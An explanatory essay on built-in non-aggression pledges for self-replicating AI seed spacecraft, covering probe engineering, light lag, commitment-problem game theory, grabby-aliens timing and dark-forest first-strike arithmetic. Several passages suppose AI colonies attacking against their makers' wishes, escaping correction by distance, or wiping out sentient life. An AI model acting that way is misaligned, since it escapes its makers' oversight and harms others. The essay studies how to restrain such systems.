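# Non-aggression pledges built into self-replicating AI colonizers

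## What an AI seed is and what a built-in pledge would have to do

An AI seed is a small, AI-controlled spacecraft that travels to another star, builds a settlement from material it finds there, and sends copies of itself on to further stars. The settlement and the AI that runs it together form a colony. Humans have not built such machines, but scientists have discussed them since the 1970s, usually under the names self-replicating probe or von Neumann probe, and mostly to ask why nobody has found an alien one in the Solar System.

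A seed may arrive to find that someone else already holds its target star or a neighboring one. Radio messages from its makers would take years or millennia to reach it, so the makers must decide in advance how it should respond. Before launch, they could build in a rule against attacking other colonies or alien civilizations. Every copy would inherit this pledge. No seed exists to observe, so the arguments about such a rule come from game theory, estimates of what physics allows, and simulation.

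### How a seed works

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself by following a stored description. Self-replicating interstellar probes are often called "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever wrote about sending such machines to the stars. As far as they could tell, the first scientist to do so was Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined machines that reproduce each time they have travelled a set distance from home. In the same passage he asked, "What if they start to mutate?"

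The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous in the early 1980s by using it to argue that aliens do not exist. He reasoned that any advanced civilization could build self-copying probes, which would spread through the whole Milky Way. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out Von Neumann probes?* says this would take about 300 million years. That is short compared with the age of the galaxy, and we see no probes.

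Robert Freitas did the first real engineering on a self-replicating probe in 1980. He started from Project Daedalus, a design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past a nearby star, and added everything the craft would need to copy itself. He listed the mass of each part, converted the list into amounts of 84 chemical elements, and compared those amounts with what a Jupiter-like planet and its moons could supply. The 443-ton payload held mining robots, balloons to collect fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere, chemical and metal processors, robots for making, assembling and inspecting parts, power plants, and a computer with six redundant stores for the machine's description of itself. On arrival, the payload would build more of itself, doubling in size about every 54 years, until it became a large factory. The factory would then build and launch new probes, each carrying one payload.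 A finished probe would weigh 107,000 tons without fuel, about as much as an oil supertanker.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a seed could be far smaller. They used exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits, whether or not anyone can build it today. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature already does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. A one-gram acorn contains a solar-powered system for making a factory that makes more acorns, so they thought a 30-gram payload, including the AI and manipulator arms, was not unreasonable. They kept 500 tons, roughly Freitas's figure, as an upper bound.

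In their launch plan, robots take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power electromagnetic launchers, so a seed needs fuel only for braking. How far it gets depends on the type of braking rocket. The distances below are present-day distances, converted from parsecs, and the last column shows how long the launch would need the whole swarm.

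| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach | Galaxies within reach | Launch time for all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 35 tons | 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

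The totals allow for two seeds per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, 99% of light speed, because a grain of dust can destroy a seed at that speed. With 500-ton payloads, the launch takes about 900 to 11,400 years instead of hours, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

Earlier writers pictured colonists hopping from each star to the next. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each seed flies straight to a distant galaxy, builds its own swarm of collectors, and sends seeds to nearly every star there at once. Two or three generations of copying would then cover every star that anyone could ever reach. Fewer generations would help preserve a pledge, since each round of copying is a chance for error. But the number stays this low only if makers choose long jumps over short ones.

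These numbers rest on uncertain assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points in their design. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, seeds would have trouble getting beyond our local group of galaxies. The antimatter rocket and the 30-gram factory are also extrapolations. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) is more optimistic about the timetable, citing a 3D-printed electric motor and a proposed way to print neural-network circuits from materials that asteroids should contain. But these are only components, and a factory that makes all of its own parts unattended is much harder to build, so "imminent" looks premature.

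### Why its makers cannot correct it later

Light lag is the delay that the speed of light imposes on any message, observation or reprisal. Suppose a colony attacks a neighbour in year 0, against its makers' wishes, and the makers radio an order to stop on the day they find out.

| Distance from makers | News of the attack arrives | Order reaches the colony | Makers learn whether it obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
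| 10 light years | year 10 | year 20 | year 30 |
| 1,000 light years | year 1,000 | year 2,000 | year 3,000 |
| 100,000 light years | year 100,000 | year 200,000 | year 300,000 |

Only the nearest few stars lie within ten light years, and 100,000 light years is roughly the width of the Milky Way. A warship would take longer to reach the colony than an order would. If it left on the day the news came in and traveled at half the speed of light, it would arrive in the same year that the makers could first receive a reply to an order sent that day. By then the war would be long over, and whatever runs the colony may have little in common with whatever started it.

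The lag can become infinite for other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and a fast seed can settle a galaxy that later moves beyond the reach of any signal from home. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a group that uses this to escape, leaving so fast for a place so distant that nobody can catch it.

Makers could program their seeds to obey orders that arrive later, after the frontier of settlement has moved on. This works for decisions that can wait, such as what to do with a star system once the colony has secured it. It does little to prevent an attack, because the colony will have acted long before anyone at home knows it faced the choice. Michaud (2013), in *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, adds that the AI that arrives may differ from the one that left, since it could connect its data in new ways or suffer radiation damage on the journey. Any restraint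 therefore has to be built in before launch and survive the trip.

### What people have proposed so far

Carrying a pledge would add very little to a seed's mass and barely slow it down. A seed needs an AI, blueprints and star maps, which might take up an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) or more. A pledge with a gigabyte of definitions and worked cases would add one part in a billion to this data. At the density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, the extra gigabyte weighs about a hundred-billionth of a gram. Data is also only a small part of a seed's mass, so the loss of speed might be about one part in a trillion. Over a voyage of 10 billion light years, a seed with a pledge would fall a hundredth of a light year behind one without, which is less than four light-days.

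This answers the worry that ruthless seeds must outrun decent ones because they carry less. It doesn't settle how much a colony gives up by never attacking, which could be far more than four days, or what the gigabyte should contain.

Armstrong and Sandberg come closest to describing a standing rule in a self-copying machine. They describe "police probes" that a civilization might spread through the universe to keep its own dissidents, or strangers, from expanding. They suggest that one decision-maker could set the programming and that it "could remain unchangeable". They do not explain how, beyond a reference to backup copies, and their rule permits force, which a pledge would forbid.

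Michaud, a retired American diplomat, treats the matter as an ethical question. He asks what rules of engagement a probe should follow if it meets intelligent life, whether its builders can give it a conscience, and whether it should watch in secret without interfering, as the "Prime Directive" in *Star Trek* demands. He also asks what limits people can impose on such machines, but he offers no design. His one firm recommendation is never to let them reproduce. A reader, Steve Bowers, pointed out in the comments that a human colony that founds daughter colonies is itself a self-reproducing machine, so the ban, taken seriously, would rule out settling the stars.

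The closest wording to a pledge is in *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* (2026), a blog essay about probes that secretly watch a young civilization before making contact. The essay assumes that any self-replicating probe must not endanger humanity, must "do nothing to harm actual or potential ETI" (extraterrestrial intelligence), and must not endanger itself. The word "potential" extends the second constraint to creatures that have not evolved yet. The constraint does not mention rival colonies, which may be more likely victims. It is also unclear whether "harm" includes failing to help, since the essay argues that a civilization might consider a probe hostile for staying silent when it could easily have prevented a disaster. The essay gives no method for building the constraints into a machine or enforcing them.

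None of these writers works out a design for a pledge, and no design by anyone else has turned up. The existing work consists of a storage argument, some good questions, and a one-line rule.

### The commitment problem

Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason why good intentions might not be enough. Even civilizations that would all be content to leave the universe empty might race to seize it. Each fears that another will take the galaxies and use them against it, and knows that the others have the same fear, so each grabs first, though none of them wants that outcome.

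Political scientists have a general account of such cases, set out by Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist explanations for war*. War destroys things, so two sides that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what stops them. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side could later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents it from doing so.

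His example has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. Both would be better off leaving each other alone than fighting, but there is no sheriff to enforce a truce, and neither can give the other a reason to turn his back. Repeated dealings often help in game theory, but not here, because the first betrayal kills the victim, so he cannot punish it.

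Some arithmetic shows when the problem bites. Let two neighbouring colonies divide resources worth 1 in total. Say that whoever attacks first wins everything with probability 0.9, and that war costs each side 0.2. Attacking is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a colony keeps the peace only if its peaceful share is at least 0.7. Both colonies need that much, and there is only 1 to go round. An even split would give each of them 0.5, against 0.3 from a war in which both attack at once, and it still does not hold. If the first attacker wins with probability 0.6, each needs only 0.4, and any split that gives both at least that much is stable. In Fearon's general form, no peace enforces itself when

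*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>f</sub> is colony A's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if it strikes second, and the *c* terms are the two sides' costs of war. Fearon doubts that human states often meet this condition. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning this way. Whether colonies would meet it depends on weapons and distances.

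Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Fearon's several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A rising side can promise to behave, but once it is strong it will want to renegotiate. The declining side foresees this and attacks before the shift. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and waiting would raise the rising side's chance of winning by Δ. If both sides are patient, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

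Young colonies are this kind of neighbour. At the doubling time in Freitas's design, a colony 100 light years away would be more than three times as large as it looks, because its light takes 100 years to arrive.

The states in Fearon's and Powell's models cannot bind their own future governments. The makers of a seed might be able to do something similar, because they write the mind that will face the temptation. If one of the colonies with the 0.9 advantage has a pledge that it will certainly keep, it no longer needs 0.7 to stay peaceful, so a stable division exists again. The unpledged colony still needs its 0.7, which leaves the pledged one with 0.3 or less. If both have pledged, any division is stable. These results require each colony to know about and believe any pledge the other has made, because a colony that does not will make the same calculation as before.

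A pledge therefore has to meet four demands. It must be worth making, even though a colony that binds itself alone may have to give up most of the resources to keep the peace. It must be clear enough for a machine to apply in situations its makers never imagined, and "do no harm" is too vague for that. It must last through the voyage, every round of copying, and however many thousands of years the colony spends changing itself. And it must be believable to a rival whose only evidence may be the light from a small craft braking as it enters the next star system.

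## Estimating whom a seed will meet, and when

How long a pledge must last before it matters depends on whom the seed meets. Another colony launched from Earth could be nearby within decades. A meeting with aliens is hundreds of millions of years away on the best-known published estimates, and there may be no aliens to meet.

### Colonies from the same home

Nobody seems to have published meeting times for colonies that share an origin, but simple arithmetic gives a rough figure. Suppose two groups on Earth send seeds to two stars, each ten light years from the Sun and five light years from the other. At half the speed of light, both seeds arrive after 20 years. Each could pick up the other's radio signals five years later, and a craft that left one colony on the day of landing would reach the other in year 30. If the seeds and the craft travelled at a tenth of light speed, the visit would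 happen in year 150. A colony would have to build for decades or centuries before it could launch anything, so actual visits would happen later. The two groups could also aim at the same star, in which case their seeds could meet on arrival.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a home government could control such colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that distance makes central approval impractical, and that artificial life, which he expects to become dominant in a few centuries, will change much faster than biological life. One colony that escapes control and keeps expanding can undo the control of all the others. His timescale of centuries is a broad judgment about politics, with no calculation to support it.

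In Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic plan, they send at least two seeds to each galaxy, and seeds launched together would land at about the same time. If two land on opposite sides of a galaxy 100,000 light years across and each colony spreads at half the speed of light, they meet 100,000 years after landing. For the farthest galaxies, the pledge would first have to survive a voyage of billions of years.

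### The grabby-aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate for meeting aliens. It models "grabby" or "loud" civilizations, which expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the space they take, and keep new civilizations like ours from arising there.

They start from a puzzle about our own date. Before a planet produces a civilization, life may have to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average and only *T* years are available, with *a* much larger than *T*, the chance that it happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a row, the chance is about

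*T*<sup>n</sup> / (*n*! × *a*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>n</sub>),

so it grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that lasts 5 billion. Cancer researchers use the same power law for the mutations that a cell must collect before it turns malignant.

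About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues estimate that more than 99% would, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. They explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that appears in empty space has to appear before then.

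Hanson and colleagues estimate the power *n*, one of their model's three parameters, from the history of Earth. If life got through all its hard steps in time, the steps should divide the available window into roughly equal intervals, however difficult each step was. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen steps, while the 1.1 billion years left in the window suggest about four. Hanson and colleagues choose six, with three to twelve as the plausible range. The evidence is thin because it comes from two intervals on one planet, and the estimates from those intervals differ by a factor of about three.

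"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" fits the birth rate of grabby civilizations to today's date, which it treats as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This requires only that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within the next ten million years or so.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. If such civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe, slow ones should appear as disks much larger than the full Moon. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit the empty sky badly. Fast civilizations would be hard to see before they arrive, because their frontier follows closely behind the light it emits. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson describes a tiny window for detection between the moment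 when the edge of an expanding bubble becomes visible and the moment when it arrives.

With these values, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, that many galaxies fill a ball with a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. Our descendants would meet a grabby civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper's two worked scenarios show where that range comes from.

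| Scenario | 1% of meetings come within | 25% come within | 75% come within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of light speed, power 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters of light speed, power 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

The published range runs from the lower quartile of the faster scenario to the upper quartile of the slower one, so meetings can fall outside it. In the slower scenario, a quarter of the meetings happen more than 2.2 billion years from now. The colonizers might also meet their first aliens after only 10 million years, if their makers are unlucky.

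The value of a pledge depends on what happens when two frontiers touch, which Hanson and colleagues leave open. In their simulations each side stops and keeps what it holds, but they note that neighbours might fight instead. Aaronson wonders whether they would fight, reach an agreement or merge, and points out that the argument about when humanity appeared works either way.

### Whether a slower seed would postpone the meeting

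Meetings come earlier in the table's faster scenario because its power of 12 bunches the births of civilizations more tightly in time, not because expansion is faster. In this model, halving everyone's speed halves the typical distance between civilizations and leaves the meeting dates unchanged. Hanson and colleagues infer the number of civilizations from our date, so if expansion is slower, there must be more civilizations to fill the universe by the same deadline, and the nearest is closer.

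Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, holds the birth rate fixed instead. His model has no hard steps. From some starting date, every galaxy has the same small chance per year, λ, of launching a wave of self-spreading machines, and each wave moves at speed *u*. The time until half the universe is full is then proportional to λ<sup>−1/2</sup>*u*<sup>−3/2</sup> in an expanding, matter-dominated universe, and to λ<sup>−1/4</sup>*u*<sup>−3/4</sup> in one that does not expand. Halving the speed multiplies that time by about 2.8 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Using this rule requires independent evidence of how often civilizations arise, and nobody has any. Anyone who trusts the inference from our date should expect speed to make no difference.

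Makers can choose the speed of their own seeds but not of anyone else's. In the grabby model, two equally fast frontiers meet halfway, so a civilization that stayed at home would wait about twice as long for the other to arrive. Sending slower seeds could therefore at most roughly double the time before they meet.

A colony also gets less warning the faster the other side travels. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a frontier that sets off a billion light years away at 80% of light speed arrives 250 million years before the frontier does. At 99%, the warning is 10 million years.

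### Whether there is anyone to meet

All of the grabby model's dates depend on the claim that humans are surprisingly early, which critics have disputed on several grounds.

One criticism concerns the hard steps. Kipping writes that Mills and colleagues "forcefully challenged" the idea in 2025. If slow environmental changes, such as the build-up of oxygen, set the pace of evolution, then the long waits in the history of life on Earth came from these delays rather than from chance. Hanson and colleagues accept that large delays would lower the power *n*. But in their calculations, a low power removes the puzzle only if planets also stay habitable for at most a few tens of billions of years.

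Earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson show how much depends on this. He also assumed that humanity's date is representative and estimated expansion speeds from the lack of visible alien civilizations, but he used a more detailed account of when civilizations appear, without the hard-steps power law. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), if no civilization expands, humanity arrives only slightly before the average civilization of its kind, so its early arrival does not need a deadline to explain it.

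Expanding aliens are no less puzzling without the hard steps. Kipping finds that waves moving at a tenth of light speed would already have filled half the universe if about one galaxy in a million had launched one since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. For waves close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough. So either such launches are extraordinarily rare, or we live in a region no wave has reached yet.

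Choosing between these requires a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Kipping argues that we can then infer very little from existing in an unfilled region, since even an almost full universe has gaps, and any observers like us would be in them. The self-indication assumption favours universes that contain more observers like us. Kipping takes their number to be proportional to λe<sup>−*k*λ</sup>, where λ is the birth rate and *k* combines the speed and the time elapsed, because a higher birth rate creates more observers but leaves them fewer gaps. The product is largest when *k*λ = 1, which corresponds to a universe that is 63% full. Other civilizations would then be common, though Kipping calls this weighting heuristic.

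In 2022, Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby model with eight uncertain quantities instead of three and found that the answer depends heavily on the choice of anthropic rule. Under self-indication, he put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1%. Under self-sampling, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, he put it between 68% and 95%, depending on how common he initially assumed life to be. This range contradicts their main result, but the self-sampling finding reverses if planets around long-lived red dwarf stars can certainly support advanced life.

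Cook also thinks that Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with two different groups. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they argue that we are early by comparing us with all advanced life. If Cook uses the wider group throughout, our early date is evidence for few hard steps or short-lived planets, which leaves little earliness to explain. Hanson called the analysis "impressive" and wrote a reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Cook conceded that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps gives separate grounds for expecting more than three, but he stood by his objection to mixing the groups. That objection seems right, and it weakens the case for the deadline, but it doesn't show that the universe is empty.

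*Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* questions whether it makes sense to sample humanity. It proposes that most civilizations, early in their history, accidentally build an AI with its own goals, which then wipes out sentient life and hoards the available energy. Most sentient beings would then live in young civilizations, without a deadline set by aliens. The essay presents this largely as intuition. Such an AI might also expand, and would then be the kind of neighbour a pledge has to deal with.

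Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reached the possibility that we are alone by a simpler route in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying one best guess for each factor, such as the share of planets on which life begins. The three researchers multiplied whole ranges of uncertainty instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The average is then about 50 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, yet there is an even chance that the rest of the observable universe is empty. Using ranges from the scientific literature, they found a 38% chance that no other civilization now exists in the observable universe. If the odds were like that, the absence of any sign of other civilizations is not a paradox.

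### Quiet neighbours

The grabby model by definition excludes civilizations that expand without changing how their territory looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky counts against loud, galaxy-wide industry but "does not rule out quiet machine expansion", and that astronomers should put more effort into looking for alien artifacts and faint traces. If such machines exist, a seed could meet them in the first system it reaches, and its makers could not have estimated the date of that meeting from observations of the sky.

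Hanson and colleagues think quiet civilizations are rare too, because they assume that grabby ones grow out of quiet ones. On their middle estimate, we should expect another quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If one in a hundred turned grabby, the expected number in the galaxy's past would be below 0.01. The ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations is also about the average number of quiet ones that a grabby civilization's final territory would contain. At a hundred to one, they would lie tens to hundreds of millions of light years apart, and many would be long dead. A colony could therefore find a weak civilization, or its ruins, well before it meets an equal.

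### How long the pledge must wait

| Counterpart | When the pledge first matters | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival seed sent to the same star | On arrival, after 20 to 100 years for a star 10 light years away | Arithmetic |
| Neighbouring colony from Earth | Decades to centuries after launch | Arithmetic, plus a guess at building time |
| Sister colony in a distant galaxy | Up to about 100,000 years after landing, following a voyage of up to billions of years | Arithmetic |
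| Quiet alien machines | Possibly on arrival, possibly never | No usable estimate |
| Grabby civilization | About 200 million to 2 billion years, with a small chance of 10 million or less, or never | Grabby model, which depends on a disputed argument |

A drafter should first cover encounters between colonies of the same civilization. If a civilization fills a ball 230 million light years in radius, only about one star in 75 lies within a million light years of the border, so almost all of its colonies would have only each other as neighbours.

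The part of the pledge that covers aliens will take longer to come into use, but it may not have to go through many more rounds of copying first. A frontier that moves at half the speed of light for 500 million years covers 250 million light years, which takes 250 generations if each jump is a million light years, or 25 million if each is ten light years. With ten-light-year jumps and a 500-year stop to build at each star, the frontier would advance at only about 2% of light speed, far below the speed inferred for grabby civilizations from the empty sky. So if seeds spread fast enough to compete with grabby neighbours, most of the wait will be time in flight.

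By the time of that meeting, the colonies will be too far apart to agree on a response. Anders Sandberg told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that news of a deal with aliens would take a billion years to get from one side of an intergalactic civilization to the other, and that the two sides might by then have negotiated inconsistent terms. If every copy still carries the same pledge, the colonies will at least apply the same rule to aliens on opposite borders.

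## Deciding whether striking first ever pays

A colony loses nothing by pledging never to attack if attacking would never have been its best choice. The best-known argument for attacking comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, in which a sociologist compares civilizations to armed hunters in a forest at night. According to this argument, called the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations do best to hide and to destroy any others they find.

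### The novel's argument as a game

The sociologist starts from two axioms. Survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. He then adds two ideas. The first is the chain of suspicion, in which a civilization cannot tell whether its neighbour is friendly, and even a friendly neighbour may attack out of fear because it has the same doubt. Each side knows that the other may reason this way. The second is the technological explosion, a sudden leap that could carry a weak civilization past a strong one before a message can travel between them and back. A civilization therefore cannot reassure its neighbour or safely wait.

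In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) rebuilt this as a game with incomplete information, in which neither player knows whether the other is hostile. Ou checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not describe the universe.

Ou's first result is that the two axioms do not imply the dark forest. Two civilizations that put survival first and share finite resources can still live in peace if, for example, they can verify each other's intentions or if attacks almost always fail. The argument needs five further conditions:

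- No authority can enforce agreements between civilizations.
- Nobody can verify anyone else's intentions, because friendly and hostile civilizations can send the same messages.
- Light lag makes every exchange slow.
- A civilization's technology can leap ahead within the time that one exchange takes.
- Striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the attacker's chance of survival.

Dropping any one of these allows part of the conclusion to fail. Ou's formal model never uses the axiom about finite resources.

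Neighbours who interact often can keep the peace by threatening lasting retaliation, but light lag makes interaction less frequent. Suppose each side gets 2 points per round for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual attack, while attacking a restrained neighbour earns 3 points once. By Ou's formula, restraint is then worthwhile if the yearly discount rate times the round-trip delay is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For neighbours 10 light years apart, the rate can be as high as 3.5% a year, but at 1,000 light years it must be below 0.035%. A very patient AI might have a rate that low. However, as with Fearon's gunslingers, the threat doesn't work if the first strike destroys the victim.

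### When fear justifies a strike

Ou treats hiding and striking separately, and the case for hiding is much stronger. Hiding is the better choice if some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough. A spreading colony mostly can't hide, because its braking rockets and swarms of solar collectors are hard to conceal.

Once two civilizations have found each other, each must decide whether to strike or wait. Let *r* be the chance that the neighbour strikes, *s* the chance that any strike succeeds, *L* the loss from destruction and *C* the cost of striking. A colony that waits expects to lose *r* × *s* × *L*. If it strikes and fails, the neighbour strikes back, so it expects to lose (1 − *s*) × *s* × *L* + *C*. Striking is therefore better when

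*r* > 1 − *s* + *C* / (*s* × *L*).

This threshold never falls below 1 − *s*, no matter how bad extinction is. A colony whose strikes succeed 95% of the time should therefore wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 5%.

The chain of suspicion then looks much weaker than it does in the novel. In the simple version, each round of "it may fear that I fear it" raises the estimated threat. If 1% of civilizations attack regardless, the estimate reaches about 10% after ten rounds and 64% after a hundred, and eventually approaches certainty. Ou's essay made this claim until a revision in September 2026. It mistakenly assumed that some peaceful civilizations would strike at almost no provocation. If every peaceful civilization strikes only when the threat exceeds 5%, a 1% threat provokes none of them and the chain stops at once. But if strikes work 99.5% of the time, the threshold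 is 0.5%, and the same 1% threat makes them all strike.

### The Hobbesian trap

Between those cases, peace and war are both stable. A colony should hold back if it expects its neighbour to do the same, and strike first if it expects an attack. In a Hobbesian trap, each side strikes because it fears that the other will.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact would be such a trap. They rely on a view in the philosophy of language that people learn what words mean by seeing others use them in a shared setting. Two civilizations exchanging radio signals have no shared setting, so they could never learn to reassure each other. Fear would then push both towards the risk-dominant option, which does better if the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back. They conclude that spreading information about an alien civilization's location would be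 dangerous, but add that a conclusion in favour of striking first "might be premature".

In Ou's model, striking is risk-dominant when *s*, the chance that a strike succeeds, is greater than (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of civilizations that attack regardless. If π is 1%, a strike that works half the time meets this condition. At a success rate of 95%, restraint is stable if both sides expect it, but a colony that thinks its neighbour is equally likely to strike or hold back does better to strike. Much of the disagreement about the dark forest is about whether colonies should expect restraint by default or consider it only as likely as an attack.

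The trap is weaker between stars than on Earth. Colonies launched from Earth would share languages, so the translation argument applies only to aliens. More importantly, in Ou's formula an attacker's expected loss is the same whether or not its neighbour has also launched. A weapon travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 years to cross 10 light years, and it can prevent only attacks that the neighbour would launch after it arrives. If both sides launch in the same year, neither strike prevents the other. The fear that a neighbour has already attacked is therefore no reason to strike.

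### A worked example

A simpler inequality separates the loss from retaliation from the loss that a colony is trying to prevent. Striking pays only if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *R* + *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the other side would otherwise destroy the colony, and *R* is the loss from retaliation if the strike fails. Ou's condition is the special case in which *q* = *r* × *s* and *R* = *s* × *L*.

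Suppose *q* is 1%, *L* is 1 and *R* is 0.5. The colony gains 0.01 by removing the threat. If its strike works 95% of the time, it expects to lose 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to retaliation, so striking leaves it worse off even if *C* is zero. If the strike works 99.5% of the time, the expected loss to retaliation is 0.0025, so striking leaves it better off as long as *C* is below 0.0075. If *C* is zero, the strike must work more than 98% of the time for the colony to come out ahead.

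The inequality omits any prize for winning, though in Fearon's example of a commitment problem the winner takes everything. If a successful strike brings a gain *G*, then *s* × *G* must be added to the left-hand side. A prize of 1.6% of *L* would make the free 95% strike worthwhile. The astronomer Seth Shostak doubts that such prizes matter, because civilizations so far apart would each have almost limitless worlds to use. That is plausible for two young colonies surrounded by empty stars, but less so where two expanding frontiers have already met.

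The inequality also compares striking now with never striking, although a colony can wait, watch and decide later. If the neighbour grows quickly, waiting makes a later strike less likely to work. The inequality also leaves out everyone except the two sides.

### Retaliation and deterrence

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, looked to the Cold War for evidence on how often a first strike could succeed. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In 1954, an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. Much as in the novel, the reasoning was that if war is bound to come, it is better to fight while the enemy is weak. The plan failed to win support partly because some Soviet warheads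 would have got through, and losing even one city was unacceptable.

Korhonen argues that an interstellar attacker would face the same problem, because four conditions would have to hold. It must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no third civilization nearby able and willing to attack it in turn. With 95% confidence in each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With 90%, it is 34%. The next table combines this with the worked example, assuming a strike that uses no resources and *R* = 0.5.

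| Chance that the neighbour would destroy the colony | Chance of escaping punishment must exceed | Confidence needed in each of Korhonen's four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 94.6% |
| 25% | 50% | 84.1% |

Korhonen also estimates how much damage a victim must threaten to deter an attack. One study assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities would deter both the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything is enough.

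The formula probably overstates the risk in one respect, because it treats any failed strike as certain to be punished, whereas Korhonen accepts that survivors might be unable or unwilling to strike back. But they could recover quickly. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing at 1% a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 would need 2% growth, but either period is very short compared with the time scales on which colonies would compete.

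Old information makes the attacker's task harder. If a colony attacks a neighbour 100 light years away with a weapon travelling at half the speed of light, its information about the target is 100 years old at launch and 300 years old when the weapon arrives. At the growth rate in Freitas's design, the neighbour would by then be about 47 times as large as it looked at launch. At a distance of 10 light years, it would be only about 1.5 times as large. The next section covers whether weapons could physically hit and destroy such a target at all.

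Deterrence works only on attackers that have something to lose and care about losing it, so Korhonen's argument does not cover fanatics or a civilization so advanced that nobody can hurt it. Korhonen thinks such a civilization would have little reason to attack, since destroying a harmless species does not make anyone safer. The most dangerous neighbours would be civilizations confined to one star system, which a single fast spacecraft could devastate. Korhonen says this includes young colonies. A seed is a fast spacecraft, so its arrival could frighten these neighbours.

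### Third parties who see the strike

If we add witnesses to the worked example, and a strike adds a 1% chance that a third party sees it and destroys the attacker, that risk cancels the whole gain of 0.01. Even a perfect strike then leaves the attacker no better off.

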